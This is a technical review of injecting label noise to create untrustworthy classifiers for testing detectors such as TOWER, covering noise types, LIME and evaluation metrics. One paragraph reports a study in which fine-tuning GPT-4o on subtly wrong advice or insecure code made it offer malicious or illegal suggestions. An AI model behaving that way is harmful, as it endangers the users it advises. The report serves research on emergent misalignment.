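# Injected label noise as a stand-in for untrustworthy models

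## How label noise is injected and what it is meant to represent

Label noise means wrong labels in a dataset. A classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories, learns from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". Training sets nearly always contain some wrong labels, because annotators get bored or lack expertise, or because automatic labelling rules make mistakes. Most researchers who study label noise try to remove it or to train good models despite it. A smaller group adds it on purpose. They take a reasonably clean dataset, corrupt some of the labels, train a model on the result, and treat that model as an example of an untrustworthy one.

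Researchers inject label noise because known examples of untrustworthy models are scarce. Anyone who builds a detector (an automatic method that scores or flags bad models, predictions or labels) needs cases with known answers to test it on. *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes human-judged examples as "rare and expensive to create". The paper introduced TOWER, a detector tuned on about 1,600 noise-trained models and tested on human judgements. Its human judging shows why such examples are expensive. Three of the authors judged 501 predictions by text classifiers. After they discarded some, mostly because a judge had misread the text, 328 remained, and only 21 of those counted as untrustworthy.

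Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023), in *AQuA*, point out another drawback of human checking when it is used to test methods that search for wrong labels. Experts normally look only at the items a method has flagged, so they can say how many of those labels are really wrong but not how many errors the method missed. Injected noise avoids both drawbacks, because the experimenter knows exactly which labels changed and can change as many as the test needs. Goswami and colleagues describe it as much more common than human checking, but they caution that injected errors may not resemble the ones in natural data.

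### Noise rates and noise types

The noise rate is the share of examples whose label is wrong. Goswami and colleagues cite an estimate that natural noise averages at least 3.3% across ten popular benchmark datasets, so even the "clean" data that experimenters start from usually already contains some errors. Rates are much higher in CIFAR-10N, a version of the ten-class image collection CIFAR-10 that keeps the mistakes of ordinary annotators. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) lists noise rates for three sets of its labels: 9.0% when the annotators' answers are combined, 17.2% when one annotator's answer is used alone, and 40.2% when the worst answers are kept.

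A rate says how many labels are wrong and nothing about which ones. For that, researchers use a noise transition matrix, a table T with one row for each true class and one column for each observed label:

T(i, j) = P(observed label j | true label i)

Each row adds up to one, and the diagonal entry T(i, i) is the share of class i that keeps its correct label. Some papers swap the indices, including *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024), so it is worth checking which convention a given matrix uses.

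Symmetric noise, the simplest pattern, gives every label the same chance of flipping and makes each wrong class equally likely. With ten classes and a 20% noise rate, a picture of a dog has an 80% chance of keeping the label "dog" and about a 2.2% chance of getting each wrong label, whether "cat" or "truck". Human annotators don't make mistakes in this pattern, because they are more likely to confuse a dog with a cat than with a truck.

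In class-dependent noise, the probability of each wrong label depends on the true class. *Conveyance* (2026), a paper on learning with related classes, uses four one-way flips in CIFAR-10, including automobile to truck and cat to dog. Each affected class has 45% of its labels changed to its partner class. Because only four of the ten classes lose any labels, the noise rate over the whole dataset is 18%, which understates the noise in the affected classes. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) explains that such flips are harder for a learner than symmetric flips at the same rate because the wrong labels are visually plausible. Theoretical work still usually assumes class-dependent noise; *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) treats it as standard.

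Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on the individual example, so one matrix no longer covers a whole class. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) gives the example of a dog photograph whose contrast is lowered until the fur, snout and ears fade, leaving a silhouette that looks like a black cat. A sharp photograph of another dog would not be mistaken for a cat in this way. Similarly, specks can fill the gaps in a handwritten 5 until it looks like an 8.

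Instance-dependent noise is the type closest to human mistakes, which cluster on ambiguous examples, and experimenters produce it in several ways. According to *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), a common method gives each example its own flipping probability and picks the wrong class by projecting the example's features onto random vectors. The errors then depend on the input, but not in a way a person would recognise. Other researchers use imperfect models to label the examples. Islam and colleagues degrade the images before several competent models label them, so that the cause of each error is known.

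### From corrupted labels to a graded set of models

Turning any of these patterns into test material for a detector takes four steps. The numbers below come from Cho and colleagues, who used label flips alongside other kinds of corruption.

1. Choose a ladder of noise levels, here 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. At each level, pick that share of the training examples at random and replace each label with a different one.
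2. Train a separate model on each version of the data, keeping everything else the same, and repeat this for several datasets and types of model.
3. Run the detector on every model. If it scores single predictions, average them into one score per model.
4. Plot the score against the noise level for each candidate setting of the detector, and keep the setting whose score falls most steadily. Cho and colleagues had 96 candidates. They fitted a straight line to the five points, ranked the settings by slope, and added up the ranks across all sets of models, since slopes from different set-ups are not comparable.

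The procedure assumes only that models trained with more label noise behave less trustworthily. This is a weaker assumption than claiming that a model trained at 50% noise is half as good as a clean one. It also means the method takes little effort, because nobody has to identify which models or predictions are untrustworthy.

A detector can succeed on this test for the wrong reason. Noise lowers accuracy, so a score that only tracks accuracy will also slope downwards, even if it measures nothing about the model's reasons. Cho and colleagues saw this risk and included among their analyses an adjusted slope, which counts only the test examples that the models at every noise level classify correctly. Fitting a line to the scores can also mislead, because a score that stays flat over four levels and drops sharply at the fifth can have a steeper line than one that declines gently throughout,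 although the gentle decline is closer to what the experimenter wants.

### Why the noise rate is not a scale of model quality

The ladder is harder to interpret because the 25% increases in noise do not all do the same amount of damage. For symmetric noise, a few lines of algebra show why the damage differs.

Take K classes and a noise rate r. An example keeps its true label with probability 1 − r. The remaining probability r spreads evenly over the K − 1 wrong labels, so each gets r/(K − 1). The true label is still the most common one as long as

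1 − r > r/(K − 1).

Multiplying out gives (K − 1)(1 − r) > r, so r < (K − 1)/K. Below that limit, a learner with plenty of data can recover the right answer by choosing the most common label. At the limit, every label is equally common, so the labels carry no information.

| Classes | Limit (K − 1)/K | Share of each wrong label at 50% noise (true label: 50%) | Share of each wrong label at 75% noise (true label: 25%) |
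|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 20 | 95% | 2.6% | 3.9% |

All three rows occur in the datasets of Cho and colleagues: IMDb film reviews have 2 classes, AG News articles have 4, and 20 Newsgroups discussion posts have 20. At the 75% level, the true label in 20 Newsgroups is still more than six times as common as any wrong label. In AG News it is only as common as each wrong label, and in IMDb the wrong label outnumbers it three to one.

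With two classes and 100% noise, every "positive" label becomes "negative" and vice versa. A model trained on such data can learn the task perfectly but give the wrong label every time. It may even base its predictions on the same words a human reader would pick, such as "wonderful" or "dull". With more classes, 100% noise means that no training example keeps its true label. Cho and colleagues report 0% accuracy at that level, so a detector that looks only at correct predictions has none to score.

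Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, extend the argument to inputs whose class is uncertain. If p is the probability that an input belongs to some class, the probability q of seeing that class as its noisy label is

q = r/(K − 1) + (1 − rK/(K − 1)) · p.

As long as r is below (K − 1)/K, the factor in front of p is positive, so the class with the highest p also has the highest q. The noise brings the probabilities closer together but doesn't change their order. A learner whose estimates approach the true probabilities as data grow will therefore end up as good as one trained on clean labels. In the experiments of Priebe and colleagues with image networks on ten-class data, accuracy fell very slowly until the noise came near 90%. An earlier paper, *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), derived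 the same limit in a different way, for training objectives whose values sum to a constant over all the classes.

The limit applies only to symmetric noise. If all the flips from a class go to one other class, the true label has probability 1 − r and the other label has probability r, so the true label stops being the more likely one when r reaches 50%, however many classes there are. The 45% flip rate in *Conveyance* is just below that threshold.

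These statements assume unlimited data, but real training sets are finite. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how far the majority argument holds in practice by adding randomly labelled copies to a fixed set of clean examples. On handwritten digits they added up to 100 random labels for each clean one. At that level the correct label makes up 11 of every 101 labels and each wrong label makes up 10, yet a convolutional network (a type suited to images) still reached 91% accuracy. They attribute this to training on batches of examples, where the effects of random labels roughly cancel out while those of the slightly more frequent correct labels add up. A simple one-layer network reached only about 40% on the same data. The convolutional network also needed more clean data as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed 2,000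 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each, and 10,000 when there were fifty.

The recipe flips labels in a dataset of fixed size, which both adds wrong labels and removes right ones. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing the right ones does more harm. At a 50% noise level, a dataset of 600,000 texts still has 300,000 correctly labeled examples, while a dataset of 20,000 has only 10,000. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* also trains its models well past the point where test accuracy peaks, so that they fit the wrong labels. Stopping earlier would have produced better models from the same data.

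Label noise at low rates can do too little damage to notice. Goswami and colleagues trained classifiers on 16 datasets with added noise of up to 40% and found most of them fairly robust. On a set of heartbeat recordings, the average F1 score, a summary of classification quality out of 100, was 72.7 without added noise and 73.2 with symmetric noise. On a set of tweets, it rose from 73.6 to 77.7 with class-dependent noise. The half-point difference may well be chance. The larger gain fits their suggestion that a little noise can stop a model from overfitting, or learning the quirks of its training set. A model trained on noisy labels is not always worse, so a detector that doesn't rate it lower may be right.

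Two datasets with the same noise rate can also differ in which training methods fail on them. Islam and colleagues compared labels from imperfect models with labels from competent models looking at low-contrast images. Both sets had about 47% noise. Ordinary training differed only slightly, with 63.3% accuracy on the first set and 59.1% on the second. But the accuracy of Co-Teaching dropped from 65.8% to 42.8%. In this method, two networks pass each other the examples they find easy to fit, on the theory that wrong labels are hard to fit. The competent models had labeled low-contrast images of many different animals and vehicles as "cat", and errors that consistent are easy to fit. Testing only on the imperfect models' labels would have made Co-Teaching look safe at this noise rate.

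Experiments on language models give similar results. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main chat models, on sets of 6,000 questions and answers, varying the share of bad answers. They then asked it unrelated questions and counted malicious or illegal suggestions. These appeared once 25% of the training answers contained subtly wrong health advice, or once 75% contained insecure computer code. An internal signal, which Wang and colleagues associate with toxic characters in the model's training text, had already risen at 5%, when the behavioural test still found no such suggestions. Deliberately written bad answers are far more systematic than randomly flipped labels, so these thresholds do not carry over to classifiers. But the difference between 25% and 75% shows that the share of bad data alone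 is a poor guide to the state of the model.

### Three things the noise can stand for

Experiments with injected noise often describe their target simply as "untrustworthy" output, a term that needs a definition. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as trustworthy to a person in some context if it works properly in that context and the person would be justified in believing that it does. The paper distinguishes this from trust, which is an attitude and can be misplaced. Under this definition, a new cancer detector may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it but not to the oncologist who has no insight into its workings.

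Cho and colleagues adopt the definition and shorten it to "right for the right reasons". A single prediction is trustworthy if it is correct and rests on reasons a person would accept as relevant. To find the model's reasons, they use an explanation, which is a list or map of the input parts that most influenced the prediction, with a weight for each. A person can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but a plausible explanation does not necessarily describe the model faithfully, and Cho and colleagues have to assume that it does.

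That definition lets us say what injected noise might represent and how good the answer key is in each case.

The experimenter has a record of every flipped label, and so knows almost exactly which labels are wrong. The exceptions are errors that were already in the data and examples that have no single right answer. George and colleagues ask whether a label counts as wrong if the input has a 1% probability of belonging to that class, and they use a threshold that the user has to choose.

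When label noise is meant to represent a bad model, the noise level only ranks models from better to worse, and the limits worked out above show that even this ranking can fail. For example, a two-class model trained at 100% noise still learns to tell the classes apart, but it swaps their names.

**A badly reasoned prediction.** Nobody knows which of a noise-trained model's correct answers rest on poor reasons, so there is no answer key for this target. Random flips also may not produce the typical case, a model that relies on a spurious correlation, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in real use. Symmetric flips are unrelated to the input, so they add no false pattern for the model to learn. They weaken the true pattern and encourage memorisation of individual examples. Class-dependent and instance-dependent noise can introduce a false pattern, because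 the errors depend on the class or the individual example.

An experiment may inject noise that represents wrong labels and then draw conclusions about badly reasoned predictions. Those conclusions depend on the assumption that label noise also damages the model's reasoning, which cannot be confirmed by flipping the labels carefully.

### Measuring a detector

Once the correct answers are known, a few standard metrics measure how well a detector performs. All of them treat the problem to be detected (a bad model, prediction or label) as the positive case.

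- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are bad.
- Recall is the share of bad items that the detector flags.
- Specificity is the share of good items that it leaves alone.
- The base rate is the share of bad items in the whole collection.

The F1 score mentioned above combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low.

Recall is measured only on the bad items and specificity only on the good ones, but precision also depends on how many of each there are, so injected noise can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%. In a test set of 1,000 items with 50% label noise, it flags 400 of the 500 bad items and 50 of the 500 good ones, for a precision of 89%. If only 6% of the items are bad, roughly the share of untrustworthy predictions that Cho and colleagues found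 by hand, it flags 48 of the 60 bad items and 94 of the 940 good ones, and its precision falls to 34%. Goswami and colleagues criticise testing at noise rates above 50%, sometimes as high as 80%, as unrealistic.

Transfer means that a detector tuned or ranked on injected problems works as well on naturally occurring ones. Even after correcting for the base rate, transfer can fail if natural problems differ from injected ones in ways that lower the detector's recall or specificity. If the cut-off chosen on injected noise is wrong for natural data but the detector still ranks items usefully, a new cut-off fixes the problem, though it won't help if the ranking fails too. Checking transfer requires human-labelled cases, but only for the final test, so fewer are needed than for tuning. A small test set makes the recall estimate less precise, because with 21 untrustworthy predictions to find, each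 one the detector catches or misses changes recall by almost five percentage points.

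## LIME and the other experiments cited as precedent

Cho and colleagues call it "a common practice" to make relatively untrustworthy models by raising the level of artificial noise, and they cite five earlier works. Only two of those works corrupted training labels, and both measured how well the models classified, not which inputs they relied on. Of the other three, one added errors to the text, one corrupted the explanations rather than the model, and one planted misleading features in the inputs. The last of these, the paper that introduced LIME, comes closest to what Cho and colleagues needed, but it doesn't flip any labels.

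### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's outputs and never looks inside. For a text, it works like this:

1. Write the text as a row of ones, one for each distinct word. Changing a one to a zero means deleting that word.
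2. Make thousands of altered copies by deleting random sets of words, some small and some large. Run the classifier on every copy and record f(z), the probability it gives to the class in question.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original text: π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²). The constant σ sets how fast the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear model g, which adds up one number for each word still present. The fit minimises the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies, so copies close to the original count most. Only K words may have a number other than zero. LIME chooses them with Lasso, a regression method that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fits their values by least squares.
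5. Read off the K words and their numbers. A positive number means the word supports the predicted class, and a negative one means it counts against it.

Suppose a classifier gives a message a 90% probability of being about atheism, but only about 50% whenever the word "Posting" is missing, no matter which other words are deleted. LIME will then give "Posting" a value near 0.4 and the other words values near zero.

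The linear fit is only an approximation. If the classifier depends on combinations of words even in texts very close to the original, no set of single-word values will describe it well. LIME also can't represent a reason that doesn't correspond to the pieces it deletes. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME hides patches of an image, and no patch is responsible for the tint.

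"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested whether the explanations were faithful using logistic regressions and decision trees trained on product reviews. Each model was allowed at most ten features per review, so that the features it used were known. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This is good evidence that the explanations are faithful for simple models, but weaker evidence for a large neural network, where there is no such list to compare against.

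### Bad models without a wrong label

The best-known example in the paper is a support vector machine classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Atheism" and "Christianity". It is right on 94% of held-out messages, but LIME showed that some of its predictions rested on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belong to the atheism group. This spurious correlation was in the original data rather than injected.

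Ribeiro and colleagues used simulations to test LIME against known answers. They trained classifiers on book and DVD reviews and labeled a random 25% of the features untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if deleting those features changed it. A simulated user saw only the explanation, and mistrusted the prediction if discounting the untrustworthy features in that explanation changed the answer from LIME's linear model. LIME had a higher F1 score than three other explanation methods on both sets of reviews and for all four types of classifier.

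This set-up gives an exact answer key for single predictions, which a noise-trained model lacks. But the key is artificial, because a random quarter of the vocabulary may well include "wonderful", and a model that relies on that word to recognise a good review is untrustworthy only by the experimenters' definition. The set-up also suits LIME, since both the answer key and LIME's explanations are based on deleting features.

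A second simulation did make models worse. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both. If the classes are equally large, a training example with one of these features has a two-in-three chance of belonging to the class where that feature is more common, but a test example has only an even chance. A model that learns to use the feature is therefore relying on a correlation that is absent from the test data.

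The LIME researchers then trained pairs of random forests (classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees) until they found pairs whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1% on the validation data but by at least 5% on the test data. The simulated user looked at a few explanations from each forest, marked any artificial features in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Across 800 runs, LIME led to the better forest more often than a method that deletes the most influential features one at a time. LIME did best when the examples were picked so that their explanations covered the important features without repeating each other.

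This test is convincing because the two forests in each pair are matched on validation accuracy, so a score that merely tracked that accuracy could not have distinguished them. The amount of artificial noise stays fixed, and the forests in a pair differ in how much they came to depend on it.

The experiments with people applied the same logic to real data. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the newsgroup classifier with a second version, which they trained after removing many of the words that would not carry over to other texts. They collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects to estimate real-world performance.

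| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would score 50% on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned very little about religion. Anyone choosing by newsgroup accuracy would still have picked it. The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, with no expertise in machine learning. They saw six words of explanation for each of six messages, then chose which classifier would do better in the real world. They were generally good at this whichever explanation method they saw, and better with LIME.

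In a follow-up, workers marked words for deletion from the original classifier's training data. Ten people did this in the first round, which produced ten new classifiers. Five more people then worked on each of those, and five more on each of the results, which gave 250 classifiers after three rounds. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although none of the workers knew that the web pages existed. Each three-round path took just under eleven minutes of human time. This supports the link between reasons and performance more directly than comparing two finished models, because removing words that people considered irrelevant improved the classifier's accuracy on different data.

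Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately built an untrustworthy model without mislabeling any training data. They trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample is small, and two of the ten predictions were deliberate mistakes, which gave the students a clue to the problem before they saw any explanations.

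Cho and colleagues borrowed one kind of noise from this paper, the message headers and footers they put back into 20 Newsgroups. The citation fits that noise but not their label flips, which have no counterpart in the paper.

### Noisy explanations of an unchanged model

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, raised noise in steps, but applied it to the explanations. The study tested whether automatic scores for explanations agree with how much the explanations help people. Crowd workers saw a text with the most influential words highlighted and had to guess the classifier's answer, whether or not it was right. On film reviews, they guessed correctly 85% of the time with LIME explanations based on 5,000 altered copies of the review, and 52% of the time with random words highlighted.

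For the noise experiment, Nguyen used a neural network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and highlighted the ten words in each review where a small change would most affect the output. Nguyen then swapped two, four, six or eight of the ten for other words chosen at random. The automatic score in the table is the average fall in the model's probability for its own answer as the ten highlighted words are deleted one after another, so a higher score means the model did use the highlighted words. The other columns give the share of workers' guesses that matched the model's output.

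| Words replaced | Automatic score | Model rightly said "positive" | Model rightly said "negative" | Model wrongly said "positive" | Model wrongly said "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 94.0% | 87.2% | 81.9% | 72.9% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 89.6% | 78.0% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 82.4% | 77.6% | 72.3% | 64.5% |
| 6 | 0.09 | 80.0% | 75.6% | 71.0% | 63.9% |
| 8 | 0.04 | 73.6% | 64.0% | 63.2% | 52.3% |

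Every row uses the same network, which classifies 83.2% of reviews correctly and reaches its classifications in the same way, however badly the highlighting describes it. The experiment therefore covers explanations that are unfaithful to their model, a case that Cho and colleagues assume does not arise. If a detector's score fell from the top row to the bottom, the fall would reflect a broken explanation, and it would be wrong to conclude that the model had become less trustworthy.

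The two measures also fell at different rates. With eight words replaced, the automatic score had lost about 84% of its value, but workers still guessed the first kind of case correctly nearly three times in four, because they could read the review, which reveals the answer when the model is right. The cases where the model is wrong are more revealing. When all ten highlighted words were random, workers correctly guessed only 35.5% of the wrong "negative" answers, worse than chance, presumably because they followed the review.

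Other parts of Nguyen's study include badly reasoned predictions from models trained on ordinary data. The film review network had learned to treat "quentin" and "clint" as signs of a positive review because of the films that happened to be in its training set. It wrongly classified one review as positive, with those names among the highlighted words, and most workers failed to guess the network's answer.

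Something similar happened with the newsgroup messages on atheism and Christianity. For one class of correctly classified messages, explanations with better automatic scores were associated with slightly worse guesses by crowd workers (a correlation of −0.16, where Nguyen had expected a positive one). Nguyen suggests that the classifier had picked up spurious features, which may have confused the workers. People have trouble using an accurate explanation of a classifier's bad reasoning because they wouldn't reason that way themselves. This matters to anyone building a detector of implausible explanations, but it is unrelated to the noise experiment.

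### Studies of dirty data

The remaining three works examine how much imperfect data harms a classifier's performance. In *Training and Prediction Data Discrepancies*, Apostolova and Kreek (2018) considered companies that train classifiers on old business records, such as accident reports labelled with medical billing codes. Experts who knew the records helped them identify typical faults, including cut-off documents, irrelevant passages, and duplicates with conflicting labels. Apostolova and Kreek then imitated these faults in three clean collections: 20 Newsgroups, about a million Yelp reviews, and a mixture of five kinds of document. Their noise is therefore probably more realistic than random label flips.

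The effect of the flips also can't be isolated, because all the faults increase together. At the 50% level, half the documents lose half their text, half have irrelevant text mixed in, and half the documents in half the categories get a random new label. Half the documents in half the categories also reappear as duplicates with flipped labels. If the categories are equally large, the direct flips change only about a quarter of the original labels, so "50% noise" here is very different from 50% in Cho and colleagues' experiments.

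Apostolova and Kreek trained three types of classifier on the dirty data and tested them on clean documents. They concluded that dirty records can produce good classifiers, which is nearly the opposite of what a precedent for untrustworthy models would have to show. At the 50% level, accuracy on clean documents was on average about 25% higher than the accuracy estimated from the dirty data itself, so a company that judged its classifier by its own dirty records would underestimate it.

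Apostolova and Kreek describe the loss of accuracy as small in all cases, which seems too generous. For a convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, the slope between no noise and 50% noise was −0.62, a loss of roughly 31 percentage points. On the Yelp reviews, the slope for the same type of network was only −0.06, a loss of about 3 points. The Yelp collection is more than fifty times larger, which leaves many more correct labels after the flips. Apostolova and Kreek measured accuracy but did not look at which words the classifiers used, so the network that lost 31 points might have kept relying on sensible words and become less certain, or might have switched to poor ones.

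The oldest study of noisy text among the five, by Agarwal and colleagues in 2007, did not change the labels. According to Apostolova and Kreek, it simulated spelling mistakes and speech recognition errors, then measured the accuracy of two types of classifier. Accuracy dropped little or not at all even at 40% noise, which surprised Agarwal and colleagues. They did not report results for noisy training text and clean test text, the usual combination when testing a detector. If anything, the result suggests that a high noise level may fail to produce a bad model.

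Xingquan Zhu and Xindong Wu's 2004 study distinguishes class noise, their term for label noise, from attribute noise, which is errors in the inputs. They examined both but focused on attribute noise because they thought class noise had already received plenty of attention. They mainly studied how errors in different attributes affect classification accuracy and what can be done about them.

A 2003 paper by Zhu and coauthors introduced a method of adding label noise that later researchers reused. According to SCI2S, a research group at the University of Granada, the method gives each example of the largest class an x% chance of receiving the label of the second-largest class, where x% is the chosen noise level. The noise therefore depends on the class and changes labels in only one direction. Cho and colleagues, who cite the 2004 study for their label flips, instead choose the new label at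 random.

One source in this line of work does touch on how a model reaches its answers. SCI2S's *Noisy Data in Data Mining* cites a 2008 paper by Wu and Zhu on the ways noise can hurt a classifier, which include its "size and interpretability" as well as its accuracy and building time. A decision tree that grows extra branches to fit wrong labels is harder to read. Some of those branches may well test irrelevant attributes, but the tree's size doesn't measure that, since a large tree can test only relevant attributes and even a single-branch tree can test for the word "Posting".

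### What random flips do to a bad reason

The newsgroup example shows why the missing evidence can't be taken for granted. In the training data, 99% of the messages that contain "Posting" carry the label "Atheism". Suppose an experimenter flips 25% of all labels at random. Of the messages with "Posting", the share labelled "Atheism" falls to

0.99 × 0.75 + 0.01 × 0.25 = 74.5%.

By the same calculation, a relevant word that originally pointed to the right class 90% of the time falls to 70%. Both words are now weaker clues, but "Posting" is still the stronger one, so the flips have neither created the bad reason nor increased its lead. By contrast, the artificial features that Ribeiro and colleagues use have no bearing on the class, but their apparent value rises from 50% to 67% while the relevant words keep theirs.

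Random flips could still harm a model's reasons indirectly. With two equally common classes, an irrelevant word that occurs in only three training messages has a one-in-four chance of occurring in just one class. Flipping labels at random doesn't change that chance, but it does weaken the link between relevant words and the labels. The coincidental links are then relatively stronger, and a model that fits its training data closely may start to use them. How often this happens will depend on the type of model, the number of rare words and the amount of data. It could be common in a decision tree trained on 20,000 short messages and negligible in a classifier trained on a million reviews.

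To find out, an experimenter could build on the paired forests by training some models on clean labels and others on flipped ones, then matching them for accuracy on clean test data, for instance by giving the clean-label models fewer examples. People would see explanations from both and say which model they would rather rely on. If they could not pick out the noise-trained models better than chance, the flips would have damaged accuracy without making the explanations look worse. None of the five cited works includes such a comparison.

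## TOWER, a detector tuned on 1,600 noise-trained models and tested on human judgements

Cho and colleagues compared noise with human judgement less directly, by tuning TOWER on noise-trained models and then testing its verdicts on other models' predictions. TOWER's average score fell as the noise rose, but its verdicts on single predictions agreed poorly with human ones. The details point more strongly to a fault in TOWER than to noise being a bad substitute for naturally untrustworthy models, because TOWER compares a model's reasons with little more than the name of a class.

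### How TOWER judges a prediction

TOWER takes the words that LIME lists as most influential in a text classifier's prediction and compares them with the name of the predicted class. Its hypothesis is that a prediction is trustworthy if those words are related in meaning to the class. For a newsgroup post classified as "space", the words "orbit", "shuttle" and "launch" would fit the class name, while "Posting" and "Host" would not.

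TOWER measures relatedness with word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which the word occurs. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. It measures the degree of relatedness, so a yes-or-no answer also needs a threshold. The right threshold differs between embeddings, because a cosine of 0.4 may indicate a close connection in one and almost none in another. Cho and colleagues used an ensemble of five embeddings to reduce the effect of a mistake in any one of them, and set the thresholds using 64,000 word pairs. A comparison can come out as "related",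 "unrelated" or "undefined", and TOWER correspondingly labels a prediction trustworthy, untrustworthy or undefined.

The comparison does not use the true label. A classifier might call an admiring film review "negative" because of the word "dull" in the phrase "never dull". The word suits the predicted class, but the prediction is wrong and so fails the first half of "right for the right reasons". Applying the full definition requires a separate check of correctness.

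### Choosing among 96 configurations

Cho and colleagues chose among the 96 configurations without using human labels. They trained four types of model on five datasets with four kinds of noise, among them label noise, bias noise and word removal, at five levels from 0% to 100%. That makes 400 combinations, or about four models each if they spread the 1,600 evenly. Bias noise is meant to make a model rely on misleading features, so it is closer to a spurious correlation than random label flips are.

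The paper ranks 96 configurations in more than one way but chooses the final one using only bias noise. Flipped labels therefore played no part in choosing TOWER's settings, so a poor result against human judgements can't show that label noise would have picked the wrong ones. The paper doesn't report which configuration it chose, which makes the human test harder to repeat and leaves unclear what kind of detector bias noise favoured.

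The adjusted slope also excludes label noise, because it counts correct predictions and models trained on fully wrong labels make none. Dropping the 100% level would have solved this for some datasets, including 20 Newsgroups, where four usable levels would remain. IMDb has only two classes, so a model trained at 75% noise should give mostly wrong answers and one trained at 50% can only guess. Only the 0% and 25% levels are useful there, which is enough to calculate a slope but not to show whether the decline is steady.

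Without the adjustment, a falling score may reflect only falling accuracy. If a model files a post about ice hockey under "medicine", LIME may list "goal" and "ice", which are unrelated to "medicine", so TOWER will probably give the prediction a low score. In an invented example, TOWER's score averages 0.7 on correct predictions and 0.3 on wrong ones at every noise level. Accuracy at the five levels is 90%, 88%, 84%, 60% and 0%, so the average score falls from 0.66 to 0.30 and the fitted line has a slope of −0.33, even though the reasons behind the correct predictions haven't changed.

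### How steeply the score fell

The trust score fell as label noise rose in every case that Cho and colleagues report, with slopes from −0.030 to −0.425. If both scales run from 0 to 1, the fitted line drops by 0.03 between clean and fully flipped labels in the shallowest case and by 0.425 in the steepest. The consistent direction is good evidence that TOWER's score responds to label noise, but much weaker evidence that TOWER detects bad reasoning, since the hockey example would produce a slope well inside this range.

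Bias noise also had a strong effect on the score. This result is more relevant, but it may partly follow from the way TOWER works. If a model learns to rely on a misleading word with no connection to the class, LIME should list the word and the embeddings should show that it is unrelated. A configuration that ranks highly on this test is therefore good at detecting words that are out of place. Natural spurious correlations can be harder to detect. For example, a model might associate a director's name with good reviews, and the name is clearly related to films even though it is weak evidence that a particular film is good.

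Deleting random words from the training texts barely changed TOWER's score. TOWER may have missed real damage, but the score could also be correct, because random deletion removes evidence without adding a false pattern. A model trained on the remaining text may be less accurate but still rely on sensible words. The experiment doesn't establish how much worse the models' reasons became, because the noise level only measures how much text was deleted.

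### Why two-class data may respond weakly

The label-noise slopes for IMDb, whose film reviews are either positive or negative, are among the weakest. This may be because the true label is no longer the most common one when the noise rate exceeds (K − 1)/K, which is only 1/2 for two classes. This explanation is an inference from the algebra, and the experiment did not test it.

In the formula from Priebe and colleagues, the factor 1 − rK/(K − 1) measures how much of the original signal remains in the labels. A negative value means the signal is reversed. The table gives the factor at the five noise levels.

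| Label noise | IMDb (2 classes) | AG News (4 classes) | 20 Newsgroups (20 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 75% | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 100% | −1.00 | −0.33 | −0.05 |

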